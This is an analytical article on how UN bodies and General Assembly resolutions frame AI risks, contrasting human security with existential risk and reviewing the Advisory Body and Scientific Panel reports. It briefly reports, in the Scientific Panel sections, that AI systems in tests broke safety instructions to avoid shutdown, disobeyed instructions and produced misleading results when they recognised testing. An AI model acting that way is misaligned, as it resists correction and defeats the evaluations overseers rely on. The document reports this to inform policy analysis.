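# Human security and existential risk in United Nations debates on AI

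## What human security and existential risk mean at the United Nations

Officials and diplomats at the United Nations (UN) describe the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. Some start from human security, the view that security means protecting people, and not only states, from threats to survival, livelihood and dignity. Others start from existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Both ideas are older than the AI debate. UN bodies have used the term human security since 1994, mostly when discussing poverty, disease and war, while UN discussions of existential dangers were long about nuclear weapons and the climate.

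Human security and existential risk are both framings, ways of describing a problem that define whose harm counts, what causes it and how to remedy it. Wording matters at the UN because its offices generally need a mandate, a formal instruction from member states authorising work on a subject, and states negotiate mandates phrase by phrase. A delegation that describes AI as a danger to patients and workers will tend to ask for different offices and spending than one that describes it as a danger to the human species.

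### Human security from 1994 to 2012

The modern concept of human security comes from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), the UN's main development agency. In its *Human Development Report 1994*, a team under the economist Mahbub ul Haq tied security to people and development instead of territory and weapons. The Cold War had just ended, and military spending in industrialised countries had fallen by 15 percent between 1987 and 1991. Haq's team wanted governments to put the savings into a global human security fund. They also proposed an Economic Security Council, which governments never created.

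The United Nations' *New dimensions of human security*, the chapter that introduced the concept, recalled Einstein on the atomic bomb, observed that humankind had survived its first test of avoiding nuclear devastation, and called for a transition "from nuclear security to human security". It said that most people's insecurity comes more from everyday worries about whether they will have enough to eat, a job, safe streets and a state that does not torture them than from "the dread of a cataclysmic world event". UNDP's *New threats to human security in the Anthropocene* (2022) repeats this passage. The dispute between the two framings therefore dates back about thirty years, to when human security was introduced partly as an argument against setting the agenda around a world-ending danger.

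The original definition covered both chronic and sudden harm. As UNDP recalled in the *Human Development Report 2014*, it meant safety from constant threats such as hunger, disease, crime and repression, and also protection from "sudden and hurtful disruptions in the patterns of our daily lives". Haq's team then named seven components:

- economic security, a basic livelihood from work or from a reliable safety net;
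- food security, physical and economic access to basic food;
- health security, access to personal care and to public health protection;
- environmental security, safety from natural disasters and from scarcity that environmental damage brings;
- personal security, physical safety from war, crime, domestic violence and other abuse;
- community security, safety from ethnic conflict and from oppressive practices within one's own community;
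- political security, freedom from state oppression.

The categories on the list overlap and leave gaps, as UNDP concedes. *Evolution of Thinking and Research on Human and Personal Security 1994-2013* (Gasper and Gómez, 2014) gives one reason the list has lasted: its categories match the portfolios of existing ministries, as health security does for a health minister. But ministries then tend to treat each category alone, although the original idea was that threats worsen one another.

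A second effort followed the UN's Millennium Summit of 2000, where Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, set freedom from want and freedom from fear as goals. The independent Commission on Human Security, chaired by Sadako Ogata and Amartya Sen, dropped the earlier list. Its report, *Human Security Now* (2003), set the aim of protecting "the vital core of all human lives" from critical (severe) and pervasive (widespread) threats. The commissioners refused to itemise the vital core, saying that people in different societies consider different things vital. They paired protection, which institutions provide from above, with empowerment, which lets people act for themselves. They also insisted that human security complements state security by covering a wider set of threats and actors and putting individuals and communities at the centre.

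In that text, the commissioners quoted Annan's account of human security, which includes the freedom of future generations to inherit a healthy natural environment. Human security is therefore not only about people now alive, which makes it harder to contrast neatly with existential risk.

Governments accepted a narrower version. In September 2012 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 66/290, *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security* (2012), whose title refers to a promise by heads of state in 2005 to define the notion. UN News (2012) reported that Jordan introduced the draft on behalf of Japan, the other main sponsor, and a group of states called the Human Security Network, and that the Assembly adopted it by consensus. States agreed that people have a right to live in freedom and dignity, free from poverty and despair, and that responses should be people-centred, comprehensive,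 fitted to local context and aimed at prevention.

Much of the rest sets limits on the concept. It does not permit the threat or use of force, or any other "coercive measures". It does not replace state security or create new legal obligations for states. Governments keep the primary responsibility for their own citizens, and outsiders help only when a government asks. The concept is also distinct from the responsibility to protect, the 2005 doctrine under which the Security Council may authorise collective action, including force, when a state manifestly fails to protect its people from genocide and similar crimes. These clauses responded to real concerns. In the Assembly's 2012 debate, according to the United Nations press account, several speakers were still cautious about the concept, some wanted to confine it to development issues identified by the governments concerned, and many repeated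 that it should not be linked to the responsibility to protect.

The people an AI system harms often live outside the country where the company that built it is based. Resolution 66/290 gives their government a vocabulary for requesting help with its own resilience, but no means of requiring the company's home government to restrain the company.

### Can the concept rank threats?

Scholars had complained about the breadth of human security well before the Assembly acted. In *Human Security*, the political scientist Roland Paris (2001) called the term "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness" and saw little in it to guide policymakers who must choose among competing goals. The same problem arises with AI. An official who can fund only one programme to address biased hiring software, cyberattacks on clinics or faked election videos cannot use the concept to rank them, since each affects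 livelihood, survival or dignity. Paris proposed keeping the phrase only as a label for a broad field of research.

Defenders have replied in incompatible ways. Sabina Alkire, in *A Conceptual Framework for Human Security* (2003), defended the vagueness, arguing that a definition has to be loose enough to be specified differently in different settings, perhaps through an agreed procedure. *What is Human Security?* argues instead that the broad conception may serve advocacy but has "limited utility for policy analysis", and that researchers have rarely used it to guide their programmes. Scholars who take this narrower view limit the concept to violence against individuals. Taylor Owen (2004), in an article titled *Human Security*, tried to settle the matter with a threshold that would include any sufficiently severe threat, whatever its cause. Gasper and Gómez doubt that any fixed ranking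 can work, because a threat that is minor in one place may be the worst one in another. They would alternate broad surveys to identify priorities with close studies of the threats identified.

Owen's answer is probably the most useful for AI, since it does not require anyone to decide in advance whether software belongs with crime, health or war. But a severity threshold covers both a harm that is happening to many people today and a far larger harm that may never happen. A budget committee still has to weigh one against the other, and none of the replies supplies a rule for doing that.

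UNDP's 2022 report also records a complaint that human security has "securitized" development and rights, meaning it has recast ordinary policy as a matter of threat and survival.

### Existential and catastrophic risk

The language of existential risk comes from philosophy. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom defined such a risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined it more briefly as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions cover more than extinction. Ord also includes a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover and a dystopia from which they never escape.

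These outcomes differ from other disasters because they are permanent. Bostrom borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit held that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the death of everyone also prevents all future generations from existing. Bostrom drew from this reasoning the rule of thumb that people should act to maximise the chance that humanity avoids any existential catastrophe.

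Catastrophic risk is broader than existential risk and means a risk of very large harm across many countries, whether or not humanity could recover. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume they edited in 2008, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested a rough threshold, under which ten million deaths would qualify as a global catastrophe but ten thousand would not. Covid-19 was a catastrophe by that measure, since UNDP put its excess deaths at more than 10 million for 2020 and 2021, but it was nowhere near existential.

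Existential risk therefore has the ranking rule that Paris found missing from human security. The rule's weakness is that it relies on probabilities that nobody can check against a record, because humanity has never gone extinct. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI that does not follow human values at about one in ten. He offered both figures as his considered judgement. A diplomat who starts from a much lower number can accept the argument and still reach different priorities.

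This vocabulary had entered a major UN document before the public debate over chatbots began. In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), issued during the pandemic, Secretary-General António Guterres presented humanity's choice as "a breakdown or a breakthrough". He wrote of future generations, long-term thinking and existential risks, and counted biological dangers, nuclear weapons, advanced technologies and environmental disaster among the extreme threats. The United Nations summary of his proposals lists a Futures Lab, a special envoy and a declaration for future generations, a new role for the dormant Trusteeship Council, a regular Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report, and an Emergency Platform for major global shocks. His recommendation on AI was mild. He called for regulation "to ensure that this is aligned with shared global values", which does not treat AI as a possible cause of extinction.

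UNDP's special report on human security followed in February 2022. In the foreword, Guterres commended it as support for *Our Common Agenda*. People working on human security and on existential risk had met by then, as the acknowledgements list Ord among the participants in a June 2021 symposium that contributed to the report. Digital technology is one of the four threats the report covers, along with violent conflict, inequality and strained health systems.

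Their chapter on digital technology shows what a human security reading of AI looked like just before the subject became prominent. UNDP's starting point was that governments usually assess digital threats through national security, and that the same cyberattack on a communications network also cuts people off from information and from one another. The AI harms that follow are concrete:

- Software that detects skin cancer tends to be less precise for Black patients, because developers trained it chiefly on images of light-skinned people.
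- Police have wrongly charged Black people after a facial recognition system produced a false match, and at least 64 governments use the technology for surveillance.
- Algorithms set the hours, tasks and pay of platform workers. Taxi drivers on such platforms average 65 hours a week, and drivers told surveyors that they could not refuse a job without damaging their ratings.
- Autonomous weapons that run on AI raise the prospect of machines replacing human ethical judgement in war, which UNDP singled out as particularly threatening.

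Nearly all of these would fit under the seven human security headings of 1994. The chapter does not mention loss of control, in which AI systems act against human instructions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Elsewhere in the same report, from early 2022, the researchers called dangerous planetary change an existential threat comparable to the nuclear one, and wrote that with nuclear weapons "the threat of extinction is evident". They wrote about AI only in terms of everyday harms.

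### What each part of the UN can do

A framing gets results only if some part of the UN has the power to supply the remedy that it implies.

The Secretary-General can publish reports, convene governments, appoint advisers and bring to the Security Council any matter he thinks may threaten peace, but he cannot bind states. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, recommends policies, creates bodies, issues mandates and approves the UN's budget. Its resolutions on matters such as AI do not legally bind governments. The Security Council has fifteen members and can make decisions that bind all member states. If it finds a threat to peace, it may impose sanctions or authorise force, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision. Expert bodies assess evidence and give advice. They include the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which reported to the Secretary-General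 in 2023 and 2024, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the Assembly appointed in February 2026.

Resolution 66/290 followed the usual sequence, and no stage of it required anyone to act. The Assembly asked for states' views, and the Secretary-General gathered them and suggested a common understanding in a 2012 United Nations report. States then agreed on the final text among themselves and requested another report on its implementation.

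That machinery suits human security, whose remedies are mostly advice, money and technical help, but it is poorly suited to existential risk. People who fear losing control of AI tend to want inspections, binding limits on development or an order to halt a system. Within the UN, only the Security Council could impose these measures on an unwilling state. The United States and China, home to the leading developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), both hold a veto there.

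### Five questions that separate the framings

Readers can identify the framing of almost any UN text on AI by asking who is to be protected, from what harm, over what period, by whom, and with what remedy.

Suppose attackers use an AI system to find a flaw in a hospital network, break in and lock the patient records. The table gives two sets of answers to the five questions about this event.

| Question | As human security | As existential risk |
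|---|---|---|
| Who is to be protected? | Patients and staff, above all those with no other hospital | Humanity, including people not yet born |
| From what harm? | Missed treatment, stolen data, deaths from delay | AI systems that can break into vital networks and that people cannot stop |
| Over what time? | Hours to months | Permanently, with this attack as an early warning |
| By whom? | The hospital and the health ministry, with outside help on request | Developers of frontier AI and the few states that host them |
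| With what remedy? | Backups, trained staff, secure equipment, care for those harmed | Testing before release, limits on dangerous abilities, power to halt a system |

Both columns describe the same event, but the right-hand one needs an extra premise. A locked hospital does not endanger the species, so it is evidence about existential risk only if the ability the attackers used will keep growing and may escape human control. People can agree on what happened in the hospital and still disagree about that forecast. The left-hand column does not depend on the forecast, but a ministry could carry out every remedy in that column and the AI system could still be used to attack another hospital. A catastrophic version of the event would fall between the two columns, with the same tool shutting hospitals in forty countries in one night and all of them eventually reopening.

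The human security column also includes facts that don't belong in the existential risk column. UNDP reported that in 2020 the median time to detect a cyberattack was 17 days in the Americas and 76 in the Asia-Pacific region. Sub-Saharan Africa had an average of 799 secure servers per million people, compared with 11,516 worldwide. The hospital's location would strongly affect how many patients suffer.

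Two other framings of AI are common at the UN and easy to confuse with these. The development framing presents AI mainly as an opportunity for growth and public services, and exclusion from it as the main danger. The hospital's problem may then be that it has no AI tools at all, and the remedy is capacity-building, meaning help with skills, computing power, data and institutions. This framing overlaps with human security. Gasper and Gómez describe human development as the expansion of what people are able to do and be, and human security as attention to what can disrupt or destroy it. Exclusion can start as a development problem and become a human security one, as it did with Covid-19 vaccines. UNDP counted 195 related patents in the United States and 14 in the United Kingdom, the next country on its list, and treated the resulting shortage in poorer countries as a threat to human security.

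In human rights law, a person has a claim and a state has a duty, and the legal question is whether someone has breached that duty and owes redress. The patient whose records the attackers stole has a right to privacy even if the theft never frightens or impoverishes her. Human security, as the General Assembly describes it, creates no legal obligations of its own, although Gasper and Gómez point out that much human security work takes its list of basic priorities from declared human rights.

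The terms "human security" and "existential" are unreliable guides to which UN texts concern human security or existential risk. Gasper and Gómez found that specialists in fields such as food security seldom use the vocabulary of human security, even when their work fits the concept. The same is probably true of AI. A resolution on children's online safety or on workers dismissed by software may express the whole idea without using the phrase, so counting uses of the phrase would miss it. Counting uses of "existential" has the opposite problem, because it includes texts about other dangers. When small island states call rising seas an existential threat, they usually mean a threat to the survival of their own countries, not the extinction of humanity or the loss of its future.

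## How UN expert bodies describe the risks of AI

Two groups of experts have written the UN's main assessments of AI risk. Secretary-General Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body for a year from October 2023 and asked it how the world should govern AI. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel through resolution 79/325 in 2025 to assess evidence and left policy choices to governments. Members of both groups served in a personal capacity, so their reports are closer than most UN texts to what specialists think before states negotiate the wording.

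### Sorting risks by who is vulnerable

Guterres chose the Advisory Body's 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominees, according to the United Nations' page *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The members included people from both sides of the argument over AI risk, such as Jaan Tallinn, who had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist known for work on bias in training data.

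The UN AI Advisory Body published its thirty-page interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), "a mere two months" after it was formed, as the law professor David Kaye pointed out in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024). The report proposed seven functions for international governance. The UN's press release, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), gave as examples scanning the horizon for risks and sharing data, computing power and talent to support the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's development targets for 2030.

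The interim report also introduced a way of sorting risks by vulnerability, meaning by who or what AI could harm. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie, in *International*, called the approach novel. Members kept it in their final report of September 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). They thought that compiling a complete list of AI risks was "a fool's errand", because the technology and its uses change too fast. Asking who is at risk, and where, would instead direct attention to the people affected and to whoever should answer for the harm. Their scheme has four headings:

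- individuals, whose dignity, health, jobs, housing, privacy or right to a fair trial AI may damage;
- politics and society, including discrimination against groups, effects on children and older people, security, elections, reliable information and social cohesion;
- the economy, including concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology, unstable financial systems, and both overuse and underuse of AI;
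- the environment, through heavy consumption of energy, water and minerals.

Of the seven components of human security that UNDP listed in 1994, only food security has no recognisable counterpart here. "Underuse of AI" comes from the development framing, in which going without the technology is itself a harm.

The scheme has no category for humanity as a whole or for people not yet born, although members warned in their conclusion against passing risks on to future generations. Loss of control is hard to fit in for the same reason, and the nearest entries are loss of human autonomy and unstable critical infrastructure. Sorting by vulnerability works well for harms that fall on some people more than others, but it helps little with a harm that would fall on everyone at once.

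Members used children as an example of how to apply the method. The report estimates that children generate about a third of all data, and they will grow up surrounded by AI. This led members to specific demands on companies and schools: impact assessments before children use a system, no experiments on children, and a right to disengage from addictive products.

### What 348 experts feared in 2024

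The Advisory Body also commissioned a survey, which the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy ran from 13 to 25 May 2024. The office received answers from 348 experts in 68 countries. Staff drew the invitation list from their own contacts and those of the Advisory Body, then added people early respondents recommended. About half of the respondents were nationals of countries the UN groups as Western, and 21 percent were from the United States. The regional balance is good for a survey of this kind, but the respondents were not a random sample of AI experts.

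Respondents saw 14 areas of harm. For each they rated, on a five-point scale, their concern that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months. These are the six areas that worried most people and the two that worried fewest, from the UN AI Advisory Body's results:

| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to reliable information, such as disinformation | 78% |
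| Use of AI by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities | 67% |
| State uses that harm individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among several AI systems | 38% |

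Loss of control falls in the second-to-last row. This doesn't show that the experts thought it the least important danger, because the question only covered the period to November 2025. Someone who expected AI to escape human control in 2040, with terrible results, could still have ticked "not concerned". The question also asked whether harms would grow, not how bad they could get. The survey does show that the experts whom the UN consulted in 2024 mostly expected near-term trouble from what people would do with AI.

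One in six respondents who were very concerned about unintended harms named agents among the trends likely to have the most surprising or significant effects by 2025. Agents are AI systems that pursue goals and take actions with little supervision.

Respondents also answered a free-text question about whom AI was likely to harm. Of 188 usable answers, 46 mentioned the global South and 43 mentioned marginalised communities, while only a few said "everyone". African respondents were more worried overall than those from any other region. Members saw these differences as a reason for wider representation, since a narrower group could set priorities that overlook what worries people elsewhere.

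### Seven recommendations and a postponed agency

In the final report the UN AI Advisory Body asked for seven things:

1. an independent scientific panel that would report every year, and at short notice when new risks emerge;
2. a twice-yearly policy dialogue, where states could also choose to share information about serious AI incidents;
3. an exchange where standards bodies, companies and others would compare definitions and technical standards;
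4. a network of centres offering training, computing power and data;
5. a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide";
6. a framework of common principles for AI training data;
7. a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest.

The network, the fund and much of the data framework would build capacity. None of the seven recommendations would allow the UN to inspect a developer or stop a system. The first two have since become the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

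The group's terms of reference invited detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timeline of a new international AI agency. Members decided against proposing one for the time being, mostly for practical reasons. They had concluded from their consultations that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within a year.

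Members also doubted the usual comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency offers states help with peaceful nuclear power in exchange for guarantees that they will not build weapons. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials, much of which governments control, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide. AI has a vast range of uses, private companies hold many of its strongest capabilities, and members expected AI-based weapons to be inexpensive and hard to detect.

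The experts wrote that they had met people who foresaw boundless benefits from AI and others who feared "division and unemployment, and even extinction". They did not know what the future would bring, and chose to concentrate on near-term opportunities and risks. But they also described circumstances that might justify a stronger institution, such as the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which they said no system showed in 2024.

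An agency created under those conditions could monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify that states meet their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. People worried about existential risk have been asking for roughly this kind of agency, and the Advisory Body accepted the idea in principle but postponed it.

Members acknowledged that waiting for the threat to appear may leave too little time to respond, because AI systems are fast and opaque. They proposed a "watching brief", in which experts would keep looking for the warning signs. They did not say how much evidence would be enough or who would declare that a threshold had been crossed, noting only that it would be up to member states to begin any formal process.

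### What the Scientific Panel found

The Panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) has chapters on seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories;
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture;
- the economy;
- security, systems and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
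- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

Military uses are outside its mandate.

Much of the evidence concerns harm to identifiable people. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos. According to the Panel, about 99 percent of deepfake videos target women and girls. It also cited a count of 82 deepfakes impersonating public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. Thirty of those countries held or planned elections around that time.

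According to the section on language, people speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of them, even though over 1,000 already have enough data and digital infrastructure to be meaningfully included. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" and "smallpox" into "syphilis". Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, so safety measures that work in English may fail in those languages.

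The Panel treats unequal capacity as a problem of power as well as access. In 2025, the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 percent, and all other countries together had 10 percent. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The Panel also repeats a figure from the UN's trade and development body, that 118 countries take no part in major AI governance discussions. In the Advisory Body's 2024 report, the same figure refers only to countries that had joined none of seven selected initiatives outside the UN. Some of them may well have taken part in other talks.

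In the executive summary, the Panel warns that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and the methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its first example is misuse by inexperienced people, in areas that range from fraud and disinformation to biotechnology. The Panel does not define "catastrophic", and the possible harms in these areas differ greatly in scale. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, whereas most fraud is far from a catastrophe in any usual sense.

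The Panel also warns about control of AI agents. It says there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow their instructions, and that cases of agents violating them are accumulating. In laboratory tests, AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested and at producing misleading results, which weakens the tests that regulators would rely on.

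In a later chapter on agents, the Panel notes that developers reportedly use AI to write 75 percent of their new code, and that some forecasters expect AI to speed up progress by helping to build better AI. The Panel believes this makes loss of control more likely, because people would find it harder to control systems that might eventually outsmart them.

The Panel gives no probability for any of these outcomes, and it never calls the danger existential or mentions extinction. Its closest reference to permanence is the statement that mistakes with AI "are not always reversible".

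### The two bodies and the five questions

Putting the five questions to both reports brings out a change between 2024 and 2026.

| Question | Advisory Body, 2024 | Scientific Panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to be protected? | Individuals, groups, economies and the environment | Much the same, with children and speakers of neglected languages prominent, and society at large where agents are concerned |
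| From what harm? | Discrimination, disinformation, concentrated power; loss of control as a future possibility | Abuse, exclusion, manipulation, cyberattacks; loss of control as a current technical problem |
| Over what time? | The near term | Now, with a warning that proof may arrive too late |
| By whom? | States and companies, which a small UN office would help to coordinate | Developers, governments and independent testers, with no duties assigned |
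| With what remedy? | Shared science, dialogue, standards and capacity-building | Independent testing, incident reporting, measurable human oversight and local capacity |

The second row has changed the most. In 2024 the Advisory Body treated uncontrollable AI as a possible future reason to create an agency. Two years later the United Nations panel reported that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems are lacking. That finding seems close to the first of the Advisory Body's thresholds, or is at least evidence that somebody should be checking whether it has been met.

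The Panel did not make this connection, and its mandate to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" would have made that awkward. Its discussion of remedies mostly describes what is missing. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders assess. It also calls a permanent UN platform for discussion among developers, states and scientists "one promising option", alongside existing summits and standards bodies.

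People concerned with human security and people concerned with existential risk could both support independent testing. A public institute needs trained staff, computing power and access to the model whether it is checking medical advice in Tigrinya or testing whether an agent obeys a shutdown order. The tests differ, though, and an institute with a small budget would still have to decide which to run first.

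### Where the Panel mentions loss of control

The phrase "loss of control," which names the danger most closely tied to existential risk, occurs five times in the United Nations Panel's report, including once with hyphens.

The term "loss of control" does not appear in the executive summary. It appears three times in the chapter of cross-cutting findings, once in a passage on deception and twice in the section on agents. The other two instances are in the chapter on security, one of the seven domain chapters, where it is listed with bias, deception and sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user). It is missing from the list of evidence gaps and from the list of planned thematic briefs, the shorter reports that the Panel may issue between its annual ones.

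Counting the phrase understates the attention the subject gets. The executive summary and the governance chapter both discuss "retaining control" over autonomous systems in plain terms. The summary also reports that agents have disobeyed instructions.

The last two lists are harder to explain away. The Panel names seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- productivity;
- jobs;
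- chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors;
- environmental costs;
- the AI supply chain;
- the effectiveness of governance instruments;
- effects on individuals and societies.

The list includes at least one extreme risk, biological misuse, which could be catastrophic. The security chapter also describes keeping agents controllable as an unsolved problem.

As of July 2026, the Panel planned thematic briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. It also listed possible briefs on AI in space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets. It did not list a brief on loss of control. The list is explicitly open ("including but not limited to"), so the Panel can still write one, and a brief on governance instruments might cover part of the subject.

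The report uses the word "catastrophic" only twice in its main text, once about outcomes and once about the harm that agents could do. beSpacific's *UN*, a post on a research blog, carried the heading "Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks", which might have led readers to expect a more alarming report. The most alarming lines from the launch came from the press release, United Nations (2026). In it Yoshua Bengio, one of the Panel's two co-chairs, said science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI "will not cause catastrophic harm", and Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, spoke of risks "to our species". Both were speaking for themselves, and neither statement is in the report that the Panel's 40 members agreed on.

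Other coverage had a different emphasis. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* led with investment and inequality, and IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) led with governments' inability to keep up. UN News listed the domains and quoted Guterres telling governments "do not wait". These four items show that editors could find either framing in the report, and that catastrophe was easier to quote from the launch material than from the report itself, but they are too few to establish how the world's press treated it.

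### How membership and procedure shaped the text

The Panel's breadth comes largely from its membership. The General Assembly appointed 40 members for three-year terms, drawn from all five of the UN's regional groups and balanced between men and women. Their fields include core AI research, applications, safety, policy and ethics. The members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. According to an announcement by Mila, a Quebec research institute, Bengio founded the institute, and Ressa is a journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio has warned for several years about losing control of AI, while Ressa is best known for her work on disinformation.

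The Panel's report draws on some members' own research. Its estimate that 1,000 languages are ready for inclusion comes from a paper that Anna Korhonen co-wrote. Its explanation of why AI produces fluent text more easily than true text is adapted from an article by Bernhard Schölkopf and a colleague. Another passage relies on a study on African languages by Tuka Alhanai and colleagues. It is natural and proper for experts to draw on their own work, but this suggests how a report by 40 specialists came to cover dozens of subjects, many in a page or two each, with loss of control as one of them.

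The members also had little time. They first met in March 2026 and finished in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report shows signs of haste. The executive summary puts the share of jobs in 2018 that were new since 1945 at over 60 percent, without naming a country, while the economics chapter puts it at roughly 60 percent for the United States since 1940. Findings about AI persuasion appear in two chapters in nearly the same words. These problems do not undermine the findings on risk, but the report reads like the work of separate teams whose drafts were joined late, and such teams have little time to argue about which risks matter most.

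The rule for agreement probably mattered too. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The UN AI Advisory Body had worked under a similar rule, which it called "majority consensus". Under such a rule, members who are very worried about AI and members who are not can both accept that reliable methods of control are lacking, but they would find it much harder to agree on the chance of a catastrophe.

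The Panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement. Its report does this thoroughly for economics, presenting growth forecasts that differ by a factor of ten and explaining why they differ. The report describes loss of control as an unsolved problem, but it provides no comparable range of expert views and does not state how many of the Panel's 40 members consider the problem urgent.

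Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a series that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The 2026 edition covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on risks that emerge at the frontier of its capabilities. It has a separate section on loss of control but no counterpart to the Panel's chapter on health, education and agriculture. Bengio therefore led two assessments within about five months that give loss of control quite different amounts of space, which suggests that the difference comes mainly from the remit and the other authors.

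The Panel takes one of its central ideas, the "evidence dilemma", from the Safety Report. Governments must either act now on thin evidence or wait for better evidence, by which time it may be too late to intervene. The Safety Report describes this dilemma for frontier AI, but the Panel applies it to AI governance in general, including both a child's exposure to a chatbot and an agent that resists being switched off.

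## What General Assembly resolutions name as dangers

General Assembly resolutions show which dangers 193 governments were willing to name together, whereas the experts on the Advisory Body and the Scientific Panel wrote as individuals. Four resolutions from March 2024 to August 2025 are central to the Assembly's work on civilian AI. States negotiate separate texts on military AI and autonomous weapons.

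### How states agree on a resolution

One government, the main sponsor, usually drafts a resolution and invites other delegations to informal talks. It then revises the draft, collects co-sponsors (states that put their names to it) and submits it to the Assembly. For some larger texts, the President of the General Assembly appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators to run the talks, then submits the result in the President's own name so that it isn't any one state's proposal.

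The Assembly can adopt a resolution with or without a vote. Any state may ask for a vote, but one objector cannot block a text that most others support. Sponsors still try hard to avoid a vote, because a non-binding resolution gets most of its authority from wide agreement. This gives every delegation some bargaining power over the wording. Near the end, the co-facilitators may put a draft under "silence procedure", so it stands unless a state objects by a deadline. In July 2025 the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), circulated the fourth revision of the Panel resolution and gave delegations until 1 p.m. the next day to object.

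Consensus favours wording that no state has to reject. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI is easy to accept, since no government wants the opposite and each can decide what the words require at home. A sentence warning that AI might end humanity would be adopted only if no government objected to a contested forecast. Consensus also keeps out some everyday harms. For example, a clause about one government's surveillance of its own citizens would probably fail. In the talks on the Panel, the co-facilitators began with a paper, United Nations (2025), that collected only the points on which they had seen "broad convergence". The absence of a danger from such a text is therefore weak evidence about what any one government fears.

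### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The United States led the negotiation of UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*. The draft listed 55 sponsors, including Brazil, Japan, Kenya, Morocco and the United Kingdom, but not China or Russia. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. By then more than 120 other states had co-sponsored or backed it, according to *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs.

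One long paragraph of the preamble contains most of the harms. States agreed that "improper or malicious" design and use of AI could:

- hold back the Sustainable Development Goals and widen digital divides;
- reinforce inequality and bias, and lead to discrimination;
- undermine reliable information;
- undercut human rights, including privacy;
- increase the risk of accidents and of "compound threats from malicious actors".

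Only the last item leaves obvious room for a catastrophe, and it is vague enough to cover a factory accident too.

The resolutions describe remedies in more detail than dangers. The Assembly encouraged states to promote testing before release, channels for users and outsiders to report flaws and incidents, labels on AI-generated content, data protection, and research on how AI affects jobs. It also called for money, technology and training for developing countries. Many of these clauses carry the qualifier "where appropriate" or "on mutually agreed terms".

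In its firmest instruction, the Assembly called on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, or that pose undue risks to people's enjoyment of their rights. This amounts to a call to switch some systems off. People worried about loss of control also want that to be possible, but the Assembly's test is whether a system is compatible with human rights, not whether anyone can still stop it. "Human oversight" appears once, and the example given is a review of automated decisions. Someone whose loan application was refused by software, for instance, could ask a person to reconsider it. The mention of oversight was probably not meant to address an agent that ignores an order to shut down.

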